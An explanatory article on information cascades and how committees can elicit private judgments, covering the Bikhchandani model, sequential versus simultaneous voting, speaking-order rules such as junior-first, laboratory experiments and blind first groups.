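# How to Get Private Judgments Before a Group Decides: Remedies for Information Cascades

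## What is an information cascade, and what must a remedy change?

An information cascade occurs when the choices of earlier people outweigh a person's own evidence, so that it is rational for her to choose the same action whatever that evidence indicates. Her choice then gives no information to those who watch it, and the next person is in the same position. A long line of people can therefore agree on the basis of what the first two or three knew. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the phenomenon and illustrated it with a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper under review. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey, describes a graver case in which patients waiting for a transplant refused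 good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

The same thing can happen in a committee. Members may speak or vote in turn after hearing those before them (a sequential procedure), or commit to a judgment before seeing anyone else's (a simultaneous procedure). The same members with the same evidence can use very different shares of it in their decision, depending on the procedure. A remedy for cascades is a change in procedure that increases this share.

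### The simple binary model

A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide one after another whether to approve or reject it. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that others cannot see directly. The signal points to the truth with probability p, the signal accuracy, which exceeds 1/2 and is the same for everyone. In the running example, p is 2/3. Given the truth, the signals are independent. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Each person cares only about being right herself, and tosses a fair coin when the two options look equally good.

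The reasoning is easiest to follow in odds. By Bayes' rule, a favourable signal with accuracy 2/3 doubles the odds that the proposal is good, and an unfavourable one halves them. Since odds multiply, their logarithms add, so the natural measure of a signal's strength is its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its accuracy. Here that is log 2, about 0.69. Opposite signals of equal strength cancel, so when people are equally accurate, only the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable signals matters. Log-odds can also be used to compare people of different accuracy. An expert with accuracy 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and log 4 is twice log 2, so her signal weighs as much as two ordinary ones.

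Suppose Ann, who goes first, has a favourable signal. She approves, and everyone can infer what she saw. The public belief, meaning the probability an observer would give using only what everyone can see, rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Bob approves if his signal is favourable too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses the coin. So his approval is weaker evidence than hers. He approves with probability 5/6 if the proposal is good and 2/3 if it is bad, a ratio of only 5:4. His approval therefore raises the odds that the proposal is good from 2:1, where Ann's approval left them, to 5:2, which is a public belief of 5/7.

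Carol comes third, after two approvals. An unfavourable signal would halve the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours approval, so she approves whatever her own signal is, and the cascade begins. Dan knows that her approval reveals nothing about her signal, so he reasons as she did. The public belief stays at 5/7 however many people follow. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol could have inferred that their signals cancelled out, and she would have been in Ann's position.

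If the proposal is good, Ann and Bob both approve it with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, which starts a correct cascade. They both reject it with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, which starts a wrong one. They split with the remaining probability of 2/9, and the process restarts with the next two people. By symmetry, the chances of a correct cascade, a wrong cascade and a split are the same for a bad proposal. In the long run, the odds of a correct cascade rather than a wrong one are 5 to 2, so the group ends up right with probability 5/7, about 71%. The chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is about 1 in 1,850.

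If each person's private signal is correct with probability p, the eventual chance of a correct cascade is p(p+1) / (2(1−p+p²)), according to Bikhchandani and colleagues. This is only slightly higher than p, the chance of being right without seeing anyone else's choice. In the running example, the chance rises from 2/3 to 5/7, which is one-seventh of the distance to certainty. The 2021 survey shows that the gain is always less than half of that distance, however accurate the signals are.

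### Voting in turn and voting at once

The natural benchmark for a group's decision is the first best, the decision it would reach if it knew every private signal. A simple majority of independent votes achieves this when everyone is equally accurate and the number of votes is odd. If five people who are each right with probability 2/3 vote simultaneously, the majority is correct with probability 192/243, about 79%. If they vote in turn, the probability is 173/243, about 71%.

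| Number of people | Correct majority, voting in turn | Correct majority, voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| 11 | 71.4% | 87.8% |
| 101 | 71.4% | above 99.9% |

The right-hand column is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are right independently of one another and that each is right with the same probability above 1/2. If both assumptions hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with (odd) group size and approaches 1. Voting in turn violates the independence assumption, and the benefit of adding people disappears almost at once.

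With five people, part of the gap between voting in turn and voting simultaneously comes from Bob's coin flip. If he always followed his own signal when in doubt, five people voting in turn would be right 188 times in 243, close to the simultaneous figure, and the long-run ceiling would rise from 71% to 80%. Eleven independent voters would still exceed that ceiling, and nothing later speakers know could raise it.

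Turn-taking is harmful here only because people see earlier choices without the signals behind them. If each person could also see every earlier signal, the fifth would have five signals to go on and would be right 79% of the time, just like the simultaneous majority, and the hundredth would almost certainly be right. The two arrangements lead to the same choices until a cascade starts. After that, if signals are visible, contrary ones accumulate and eventually reverse a mistake. If only choices are visible, later people can't learn what those signals were, and the outcome depends on the order in which signals arrive. Two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones produce unanimous approval, while the same four signals in reverse order produce unanimous rejection.

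The underlying reason, as Sato and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, is that with two possible signals and two possible actions, and leaving ties aside, an observed action either reveals the signal perfectly or adds no information. In richer settings with two states and finitely many actions, a group can stay wrong forever if private signals are limited in strength. But if some people occasionally hold arbitrarily strong evidence, one of them will eventually overturn a mistaken consensus. Chen (2026) proved in *Herding with Multiple States* that with three or more states, the outcome can also depend on people's initial beliefs. Most committees, though, are small, and their members' evidence is of limited strength, so the simple model is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, if not to its size.

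### Who gains from copying

Everyone in the model reasons correctly. Carol, after two approvals, is right with probability 5/7 if she copies and 2/3 if she follows her own signal, so following her signal would lower her chance of being right by 1/21, or just under five percentage points. Now suppose that she follows it anyway and the others know this. Dan can then combine her signal with his own and reject if both are unfavourable, which raises his chance of being right from 15/21 to 16/21. His gain equals Carol's loss, and everyone after him gains at least as much. With ten people after her, their combined gain would be at least ten times her loss, but she would get none of it.

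Economists call this an information externality. Hiding earlier judgments helps only if someone combines the private ones afterwards. In an unfinished draft, *Informational Cascades Are Good, Not Bad*, the Indiana University economist Eric Rasmusen (2020) points out that a cascade looks bad only when compared with an ideal in which people pool what they know. If people can't see earlier choices and get no other information instead, each has only her own signal, and in the running example she is right 67% of the time instead of 71%. His objection is sound for individual choices, such as which treatment a doctor prescribes. A committee is different because someone counts the votes, which pools the members' judgments.

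Rasmusen adds that when evidence takes effort to collect, people who act in turn avoid duplicating one another's work, which narrows the advantage of pooling everyone's independent research. He expected voting in turn to be better than voting simultaneously once this effort is counted, but he did not prove it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in an experiment published in 1997. Six people guessed in turn which of two urns was in use. Before guessing, each heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, which pointed to the correct urn with probability 2/3. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 sequences, and at least one cascade formed and broke in 27%. People whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

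A cascade has little chance to break in a line of six people. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues therefore used lines of 20 or 40 students in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). Each student received a signal that was correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9, and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences and broke in 297 of them. In theory, each sequence should have contained one cascade that never ended, but the average was between 3 and 7.5 cascades per sequence, depending on the set-up.

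Goeree and colleagues found that 84% of the people who broke a cascade held a signal against it, so those who came later had good reason to take notice. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke gave way to correct ones, while fewer than 6% of the correct cascades that broke gave way to wrong ones. They explain this by proposing that people err at random, though less often when they would lose more by it, and that others allow for these errors. If so, every choice carries a little information, and in an endless sequence the public belief converges on the truth, but a real committee stops long before that. Even in these long sequences, when a wrong cascade broke and another cascade followed, the new one usually settled on the same wrong answer.

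People also copy others less than would be optimal in theory. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and estimated that the average participant contradicted her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Carol's odds are 5 to 4, so the average participant in her place would have followed her own signal. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, little more than they would have earned by choosing at random. People who stick to their own signals in this way lower their own payoffs but help those who choose later, because their choices reveal more information. Real cascades should therefore start later than the model implies and rest on more evidence, so a remedy has somewhat less to correct than the 71% figure suggests.

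### Other reasons why groups agree

Agreement alone does not prove a cascade. Five people who judge independently, each with a 2/3 chance of being right, all agree about 14% of the time, and far more often when the evidence is clear. Bikhchandani and colleagues listed older explanations of uniform behaviour: sanctions against deviants, benefits from doing what others do (as with a common technical standard), a preference for conformity, and open communication about the merits of the options. A speaker may also copy others to look well informed, which is called reputational herding.

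These causes differ from a cascade in how the agreement responds to news. A cascade is fragile: at a public belief of 5/7, a single unfavourable signal that everyone can see lowers the odds to 5 to 4, and the next person with an unfavourable signal of her own will reject. Where members fear the chair, the same news may change their minds without changing their votes. A secret ballot deals with the fear, but it does much less against a cascade if members have already heard each other's views in turn, because the cascade has already shaped what they believe.

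Shared evidence is a separate problem that no voting procedure can solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes may not be statistically independent even when no voter influences another. Jurors who heard the same witness will tend to be right or wrong together, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. If every member of a panel relies on the same test report, and the report is misleading one time in ten, the majority will be wrong about one time in ten, however large the panel is. A simultaneous vote preserves the differences between people's evidence, but if there are no differences, the group needs new evidence.

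### What a remedy can change

In this model, the designer of a procedure can change four things, including the order in which members speak and when they commit to their judgments. An expert who is right 80% of the time starts a cascade on her own if she speaks first, because an ordinary signal cannot outweigh hers. If she speaks third, after two approvals, an unfavourable signal is still strong enough to make her reject, and everyone learns from it. Members can also commit to their judgments before they hear anyone else's, as in the right-hand column of the table, as long as somebody then combines the results.

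Payoffs matter because Carol takes the risk of acting independently, while others get the benefit. If her signal is unfavourable, she has a 5/9 chance of being right if she copies the majority and a 4/9 chance if she follows her signal. To change her choice, the reward for being right against the majority would have to be more than 25% larger than the ordinary reward. Finally, a remedy can change what people see. Members can publish the signals behind their choices, or give more detailed answers than approve or reject. The 2021 survey notes that cascades do not occur when actions respond to every small difference in belief, which is possible when members state probabilities instead of voting yes or no.

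## Does it help if the most junior person speaks first?

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around the year 200, set the order in which judges spoke in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. In disputes over money or ritual purity, the most respected judge gave his opinion first. In capital cases the judges began "from the side", where the junior members sat. A note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* explains that the senior judge's authority might otherwise influence the juniors. The Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, gives much the same reason in Sacred Texts' *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), translated by Herbert Danby, which says that juniors should not base their opinion on that of their seniors. According to the same translation, twenty-three judges tried a capital case and three tried any other, so capital cases had many juniors to influence. Economists use the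 term "anti-seniority rule" for having the least expert or least senior person speak first and the most expert last.

*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) quotes a reference book saying that US Supreme Court justices once discussed each case in order from most senior to most junior, then voted in the reverse order, largely to spare the newer justices pressure from long-serving ones. More recently, the justices' opening comments have usually revealed their votes, so a separate vote has been mostly unnecessary.

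A senior judge cannot intimidate or persuade a junior one who speaks first. The Court's old practice could help only with intimidation, because the newest justice had heard all her colleagues before she voted.

### Experts who want to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen, two economists, asked whether the anti-seniority rule gets the most information out of a committee. In their model, a chair fixes the order in advance and each expert speaks once, in front of the others. Everyone knows how accurate each expert is on average, but not even the expert herself knows whether she is a good forecaster or a poor one. The chair then decides, giving each opinion its proper weight. Outsiders later learn the truth and compare it with what each expert said. The experts care only about their resulting reputation.

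Suppose good forecasters are right 5/6 of the time, poor ones are right half the time, and an expert is equally likely to be either. Her accuracy is then 2/3. If she turns out to be right, the probability that she is a good forecaster rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and if she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 1/4. So she wants to say whatever is most likely to prove correct.

Now suppose the public belief that a proposal is good is 4/5, and her signal is unfavourable. The signal halves the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, so the proposal is still probably good. If listeners took her at her word, she could expect a reputation of 1/2 for speaking in favour and 3/8 for speaking against. She would therefore speak in favour whatever her signal was. Listeners can work this out, so they learn nothing from what she says.

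In general, an unfavourable signal of accuracy r exactly cancels a public belief of r. An expert of accuracy r therefore reveals her signal only when the public belief lies between 1−r and r, or between 1/3 and 2/3 for an accuracy of 2/3. Outside this range she herds, meaning that she says what everyone expects. At the edge of the range she is indifferent. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that she then reveals her signal, whereas Bob in the previous section tossed a coin.

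When there are two possible signals, a person who cares only about being right, as in the cascade model, behaves in exactly the same way. The results on speaking order hold for both motives.

### How junior-first can silence the wrong person

In log-odds, the public belief is zero when both options are equally likely, positive when it favours approval and negative when it favours rejection. An expert reveals her signal if her strength, also in log-odds, is at least as great as the public belief's distance from zero.

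Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts, A, B, C and D, whose accuracies are 5/8, 9/14, 25/34 and 5/6. Their signals have strengths of about 0.51, 0.59, 1.02 and 1.61. Suppose A, B and C have favourable signals and D has an unfavourable one. The favourable signals add up to 2.12, which outweighs D's 1.61, so a chair who knew all four signals would approve.

| Turn | Junior first: A, B, C, D | Alternative: A, B, D, C |
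|---|---|---|
| 1 | A speaks in favour: +0.51 | A speaks in favour: +0.51 |
| 2 | B speaks in favour: +1.10 | B speaks in favour: +1.10 |
| 3 | C herds: still +1.10 | D speaks against: −0.51 |
| 4 | D speaks against: −0.51 | C speaks in favour: +0.51 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Under the anti-seniority rule, the public belief is 1.10 when C speaks, just above her strength of 1.02, so she would speak in favour whatever her signal. Her signal is in fact favourable, but the chair cannot tell and so cannot count it. D then outweighs A and B, and the chair rejects. If D speaks third instead, her dissent brings the public belief back within C's range, and C's opinion decides the outcome.

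In this committee, the junior-first order always produces a decision that matches D's signal, and it is right 83.3% of the time. Letting D speak first is equally accurate, because everyone else then follows her regardless of their own signals. The order A, B, D, C raises accuracy to 85.3%. The junior-first order therefore brings out more opinions here than the opposite order does, but the extra opinions never change the decision.

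Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest a modified rule. The chair starts with the least expert member and works upwards, but moves anyone who might herd when her turn comes to the end. If the chair has to move only one person, the committee always reaches the first best, because a last speaker herds only when her signal could not have changed the decision.

### Why there is no universal order

The modified rule does not work for every committee. With four experts, some order always achieves the first best, but the right order depends on their relative strengths. For example, if D were weaker than A and B combined, the order C, D, B, A would work and A, B, D, C would not. If one expert outweighs all the others combined, the right decision follows her signal and any order works. Otherwise, letting the most expert member speak first is always a mistake, because nobody after her would dare to disagree.

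The starting belief also matters. A panel reviewing something that nearly everyone expects to pass should begin with a person whose evidence could overturn that expectation. Suppose everyone thinks a proposal has a 75% chance of being good, which is odds of 3:1, and two experts have accuracies of 2/3 and 80%. If the weaker expert speaks first, an unfavourable signal would only lower the odds to 3:2, so she speaks in favour whatever her signal is. If the stronger expert then reports an unfavourable signal, the odds fall to 3:4 and the chair rejects the proposal. If the stronger expert had gone first, the odds would have been 3:4 when the weaker expert's turn came. She would then have revealed her signal, and a favourable one would have raised the odds to 3:2 and led the chair to accept.

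Members of similar ability pose the hardest problem. Suppose five experts are so close in accuracy that any three outweigh any two. If the first two agree, the third cannot outweigh them and herds, as do the fourth and fifth. When the last three all hold the opposite signal, the chair makes the wrong decision. Changing the order does not help, even if the chair chooses each speaker after hearing the one before, because any two who speak first and agree will make the rest herd. Simultaneous reports would reveal all five signals. The loss is modest, though, at less than two percentage points for the five voters in the previous section if they follow their own signals when in doubt.

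Such a committee can even do worse when some of its members become better informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a committee of five with strengths in the proportions 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, adjusted slightly so that the two strongest just outweigh the other three. One speaking order achieves the first best. If the two weakest then improve very slightly, the bottom three outweigh the top two, and the problem just described arises. Whichever pair speaks first, their agreement can silence three people who together know more. The slight gain in accuracy does not make up for this, even in the best new order.

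### When the majority decides

Many committees give every vote equal weight. Letting junior members go first has another drawback in these committees, because the juniors may form a majority before the best expert has voted.

Alpern and Chen (2020), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, studied juries of three who vote in turn, each for the verdict she thinks more likely. In their model, the strength of each juror's private evidence varies from case to case, so even an able juror sometimes has almost no useful evidence. They proved that the verdict is most reliable when the juror of middle ability votes first, the most able second and the least able last. They also proved that voting in order of seniority, from most to least able, is more reliable than the reverse whenever the three differ in ability.

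By their formula, jurors who would be right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time on their own reach a correct verdict 73.0% of the time in the best order, 72.3% in senior-first order and 69.9% in junior-first order. The junior-first jury does slightly worse than its most able member would alone. In the best order, the most able juror votes second, so that she can rely on the vote before hers when her own signal is weak.

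Senior-first order helps more as the jury gets larger. Alpern and Chen simulated a million random juries at each of several sizes. With five jurors, the verdict was correct 74.7% of the time in senior-first order and 69.9% in junior-first order. With eleven, the figures were 81.1% and 74.4%. The simulated jurors ranged from nearly useless to very able, which increases the benefit of hearing the able ones early. The gap would be smaller for a panel of specialists.

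The best order also depends on what members reveal. Alpern and Chen found that if each juror discloses her signal along with her vote, senior-first is the best order for a jury of any odd size. No one's evidence is lost in that case, and the early voters, who have heard the least from others, should be those with the best evidence of their own.

### Experiments on speaking order

Sasaki (2005), in *Signal Qualities, Order of Decisions, and Informational Cascades*, compared the two orders in an experiment with 66 undergraduates at Keio University in Japan. Six students at a time guessed in turn which of two equally likely states was true. Before guessing, each drew a marble from a different box of 20, in which 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% or 80% of the marbles had the colour that pointed to the true state. Everyone knew how accurate the draw at each position was. A correct guess earned 200 yen,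 about $1.84 at the time. The students played 112 rounds in ascending order of accuracy and 60 in descending order.

In descending order, the second student should copy the first, because a signal that is 75% accurate cannot outweigh one that is 80% accurate. In ascending order, the fourth student should be the first to copy, and only if the first three agree.

| Result | Junior first | Senior first |
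|---|---|---|
| Individual guesses that were correct | 69.5% | 81.9% |
| Rounds in which every guess matched the student's own signal | 58.0% | 20.0% |
| Rounds in which someone copied and all six were right | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| Rounds in which someone copied and all six were wrong | 1.8% | 10.0% |

Having the most senior student speak first was better for the average student but riskier, because when that student drew a misleading marble, all the others often followed. Having the most junior student speak first revealed far more private signals.

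The first row of the table counts individual guesses, however, and a committee makes one decision. Students in senior-first rounds did about as well as if they had all copied the first student, whose signal was right 80% of the time. Students in junior-first rounds did little better than if they had followed their own signals, which were right 67.5% of the time on average. But a chair who knew all six signals and weighed them correctly would be right about 85% of the time. Junior-first is therefore more promising if somebody combines the opinions afterwards, while senior-first is better if each person acts on her own. Sasaki did not test how well a chair could decide from the guesses, and a chair would not know in which rounds the students had followed their own signals.

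According to Sasaki's analysis, the sixth student in a junior-first round should also copy once the first three agree, but this seems to be a mistake. The first three signals have a combined strength of 1.23 and hers has a strength of 1.39, so she should follow her own signal, as D does in the four-expert example. As the most accurate member, she can still correct the group, though the fourth and fifth students cannot.

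A recent experiment with AI language models is evidence against the anti-seniority rule. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set up panels of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models answered multiple-choice questions in a fixed order over four rounds, and each could read everything the others had already written. The majority answer in the last round became the panel's answer. Across ten pairings of models and 798 questions, the panels were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The stronger models scored 62.3% on their own.

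Xu and colleagues also looked at questions that the stronger and weaker models had answered differently when asked separately, and where the panel then chose one of those two answers. The panel chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable raised the accuracy of panels where it spoke last by 1.6 percentage points.

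This fits Alpern and Chen's result for majority votes, since two weaker members who agree can outvote a better one. The experiment is an imperfect test of cascades because the models exchanged arguments as well as answers, and each spoke four times. The two weaker models were also copies of each other, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement poor evidence.

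### Speakers who want a particular outcome

All the speakers so far want to be right, or at least to look right, but some members of real committees want the proposal to pass or fail. A moderate bias of this kind can help. If the public belief strongly favours approval, an expert who cares only about her reputation will speak in favour whatever she has seen. An expert who would gain from a rejection is more willing to risk speaking against it, so the chair can still learn something from what she says. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore expect debate to last longer in a committee whose members have different leanings, as long as none is so partisan that she would say the same thing whatever the evidence. They point to the British House of Commons, where the Speaker calls members from alternate sides.

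Other models also support hearing people with opposed interests in turn. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) assumes that people lose more by misreporting the larger the lie. Under that assumption, consulting people with opposed interests publicly and one at a time is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and as lean as possible. Evans and Reiche, in *Sequential Communication*, consider one biased and one unbiased expert, and find that the best order depends on how likely each expert thinks a conflict is. In some cases the chair should hear the unbiased expert first to silence him.

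Sometimes the chair cannot tell who is biased. Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025), in *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*, studied this problem with online product reviews in mind. All the reviewers know the true quality of a product. Honest ones report it in broad grades, and biased ones want the reader to think it is as high as possible. Reviewers write without seeing one another's reviews, and a platform chooses the order the reader sees them in. She reads them one at a time, and each takes a little effort. She stops at the first review that gives less than the top grade, because she takes it to be honest.

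A biased reviewer can exploit this by giving a poor product the second-highest grade, because the reader then believes him and stops. If he gives it the top grade, she keeps reading, and an honest reviewer may expose him. The temptation is strongest for an early reviewer with many others after him and absent for the last. Removing it requires grades coarse enough that the second-highest is not very attractive, but coarse grades give the reader less information.

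A random order gives every reviewer some chance of being last, which no fixed order can do. With two reviewers, each honest with probability 1/2, Le Quement and colleagues' condition implies that the reviews can distinguish at most three grades of quality if the order is fixed and known, and at most four if the platform tosses a coin to set the order. When reviewers differ in reliability, the best fixed order puts the most reliable first, but a suitable random order, in which more reliable reviewers come first more often but not always, does better. Removing reviewers who are probably biased can leave the reader worse off, because some of them might have been honest.

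The random order works only if reviewers do not know their place in it when they write and readers do not know which reviewers are reliable. Readers who knew would start with the most reliable reviewer, and the order would no longer be random. The result is therefore more useful for written submissions from outside parties than for a meeting of colleagues who know each other.

### What a chair could conclude

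A chair who will weigh the opinions herself should let junior members speak before the most expert one, unless the group starts with a strong expectation that only the expert could overturn. Once two or three juniors have agreed, she should skip ahead to someone whose evidence is strong enough to contradict them, and let the members in the middle follow. This is easier to do during the meeting than to plan. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that a chair who chooses each speaker after hearing the last has more options than one who fixes the order beforehand, and never has to call on someone who would herd while a credible speaker is still waiting.

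If members vote in turn and the majority decides, the most expert member should vote early, and in a group of three she should vote second.

Letting people choose when to speak can work well with two experts, but it is riskier in a larger group. Demirbaş, in *Information aggregation and the order of speech in debates*, found that two career-minded experts reveal more this way than in any fixed order. In larger groups, the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which everyone waits for her to act and then immediately copies her, so the whole group relies on a single signal. This loses little information when there are only two experts, because the second expert's signal could rarely have outweighed the first's, but in a group of ten the other nine signals combined may be worth much more than hers.

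All of this advice assumes that the chair knows how accurate each member is, and rank is an imperfect guide to that. A senior manager may know less about a technical question than the engineer who ran the tests, in which case the manager should speak early. There is still some reason to protect junior members, whatever their expertise. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that junior members probably worry more about their reputation than colleagues near the end of their careers. A junior member may therefore keep evidence to herself once a senior colleague has spoken, even if it is strong enough to change the decision.

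The possible gain also depends on how much the members differ in expertise. In the four-expert example, the best order raised the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points. In a panel of equally qualified specialists, the order doesn't matter. The chair can do more there by having members commit to their judgments before they hear anyone else's, as US drug panels began to do when they stopped voting in turn.

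## When should judgments be collected before discussion?

If a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, each member in a simultaneous vote follows her own signal, so the chair learns everything the members know. If the members differ in accuracy, the chair must also know who cast which vote, so Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that votes are signed.

In most decisions, one option looks more likely to be right from the start. For example, a product that reaches its final safety review has usually passed earlier tests, and most reviewers expect to approve it.

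### Verdicts and evidence

Suppose seven reviewers examine a product that everyone initially thinks is safe at odds of 9 to 1, and each receives a signal that is correct two-thirds of the time. An alarming signal halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, so a reviewer who receives one still thinks the product is probably safe and votes "safe". All seven therefore vote "safe" whatever their signals, even though none of them has copied another. Their shared starting belief outweighs each person's evidence, just as the early votes do in a cascade, and sealed ballots don't prevent this.

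The chair learns much more if she asks the reviewers what they found and combines the answers herself.

| Alarming signals | Reassuring signals | Sealed vote | Odds that the product is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7–0 for "safe" | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 2 | 7–0 for "safe" | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| 6 | 1 | 7–0 for "safe" | 9 to 32 | 22% |
| 7 | 0 | 7–0 for "safe" | 9 to 128 | 7% |

At least six of the seven signals will be alarming for 26% of unsafe products and for fewer than 1% of safe ones. The committee would therefore stop about a quarter of the unsafe products that the sealed ballot passes unanimously.

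The difference is larger if mistakes in one direction do more harm. If approving an unsafe product does four times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, a reviewer should approve only when the odds that the product is safe are better than 4 to 1. A reviewer who sees one alarming signal still puts those odds at 4.5 to 1, so the sealed vote is still unanimous for approval. A committee that pools its evidence would reject after five alarming signals, which would stop 57% of unsafe products and fewer than 5% of safe ones.

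Reviewers can also state probabilities. One with an alarming signal would say 82% and one with a reassuring signal 95%, so the chair can tell them apart. Averaging the figures gives the wrong answer, though. With six alarms and one reassurance, the average is 84%, while the correct probability is 22%. Each reviewer has already included the 9-to-1 starting belief in her answer, and averaging doesn't combine the strength of the six alarms. The chair has to work out the factor by which each reviewer changed the starting odds, then multiply those odds by all seven factors.

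The benefit of collecting judgments first depends on honest answers. A reviewer who mainly wants to look well informed, like the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, would in this case keep quiet about an alarming signal even in a private report, if nobody could check her finding. The chair can rely more on evidence that can be checked, such as a test log, or on reports made under a payment rule that makes it profitable for reviewers to state their true probabilities.

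### When speaking in turn does better

Because of this problem, a sequential procedure can work better than a simultaneous vote when the starting belief is lopsided. In the previous section's example of a proposal that is good at 3 to 1, the weaker of two experts revealed her signal only if the stronger one had already spoken against the proposal. With the stronger expert first, the chair is right 83% of the time, as often as if the chair knew both signals. In a simultaneous vote, the weaker expert always says "good", so the chair learns only the stronger expert's signal and is right 80% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest having a few people speak openly until the public belief is close to even, then having the rest report simultaneously.

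*Good Information Cascades* (Wiedman, 2014), written in response to the US drug regulator's switch to simultaneous voting, gives another reason to let experts vote in turn. In its model, three experts advise a chair on a question with two answers that start out equally likely. Each expert knows whether she is competent, but nobody else does, and each wants her vote to be right. When they vote in turn, an incompetent expert copies the vote before hers, because whoever cast it is, on average, better informed than she is. A competent expert follows her own signal unless the votes against it are too strong. Anyone who contradicts the previous vote must therefore be competent, so the chair can give her vote more weight.

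The copying destroys the incompetent experts' information, so the chair gains only if the dissenters' votes tell her more than she loses. For competent experts who are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones who are right 60% of the time, Wiedman's model gives these results:

| Share of experts who are competent | Chair is right, voting in turn | Chair is right, voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
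| 10% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 95.4% |

A group seldom has a competent expert to discover if such experts are rare. If they are common, they start to copy one another, and a simultaneous vote is already reliable.

The gain in the middle row also requires a chair willing to overrule two votes with one. If she followed the majority of votes cast in turn, she would be right 83.6% of the time, slightly less often than with a simultaneous vote. Wiedman adds that the result changes if experts care about their reputation. Contradicting the previous speaker would make an expert look competent, so incompetent experts would sometimes do it too, and a dissenting vote would no longer prove competence.

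Members' motives matter in other models too. Wiedman cites Dekel and Piccione (2000), who found that voting in turn works as well as voting simultaneously when members care only about the group's decision and not about whether their own votes were right. Cascades do not arise in that setting. The case for simultaneous reports is therefore strongest when members want to be personally right and both answers seem about equally likely at the start.

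### A first group that cannot see the others

In many settings, nobody combines the judgments. Hospitals, for example, adopt a treatment one after another, and each decides for itself. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, asked whether a planner should make some people, whom he calls guinea pigs, decide early without seeing anyone else's choice. Their choices reveal their signals, and everyone who comes later can learn from all of them. He also suggests that firms may promote their products to get the same effect, since a firm with a good product loses sales if a few unlucky early choices turn the herd against it.

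The guinea pigs are right less often, because they have only their own signals to go on. In the running example, a first group of ten would be right 67% of the time, and people who come long after them would be right about 88% of the time. With a first group of twenty, those later people would be right 95% of the time. In a population of 1,000, adding the ten extra guinea pigs would lose about two correct decisions and gain about sixty. In a population of 30, it would still lose about two but gain fewer than one. Fiore and Morone (2008), in *A Simple Note on Informational Cascades*, summarise Sgroi's result as showing that having one person decide alongside the first is better than ordinary turn-taking and having everyone do so is worse, so the best size for the first group lies somewhere in between.

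In *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016) used simulations to find the best group sizes when signals are right 60% of the time. They also tried several blind groups in succession, in which members see the choices of all earlier groups but not their own group's.

| Population | Best size of a single first group | Correct choices | Best size of each successive group | Correct choices |
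|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 70.3% | 7 | 72.4% |
| 50 | 16 | 73.7% | 11 | 75.9% |
| 70 | 22 | 76.4% | 15 | 78.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 79.0% | 21 | 81.1% |

Successive groups do better because the first group sometimes splits almost evenly, which leads members of the next group to rely on their own signals. If those members cannot see each other's choices, the people after them can use all of those signals.

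This works only if later groups read the earlier choices correctly, and they may not. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which people made their choices four at a time. Participants used the choices they saw so badly that, on average, they would have done much better to ignore them and rely only on their own information.

In a laboratory experiment, Fiore and Morone had ten students decide in turn whether to invest in a product. Each student received a signal that was right 75% of the time. In one version everyone saw all earlier decisions, and in the other the first four students saw none. Each version ran for 40 rounds. Students who sensibly followed earlier choices against their own signals were wrong 27 times in the first version and 9 times in the second. Overall, 64% of decisions were correct in the first version and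 79% in the second.

Luck explains part of this improvement. The theoretical earnings that Fiore and Morone report imply that the first student's signal was right only 45% of the time in the version with everything visible, while the first four students' signals were right 80% of the time in the other version. Cascades that start from bad signals go wrong more often under any rule. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the true effect is probably smaller than fifteen percentage points.

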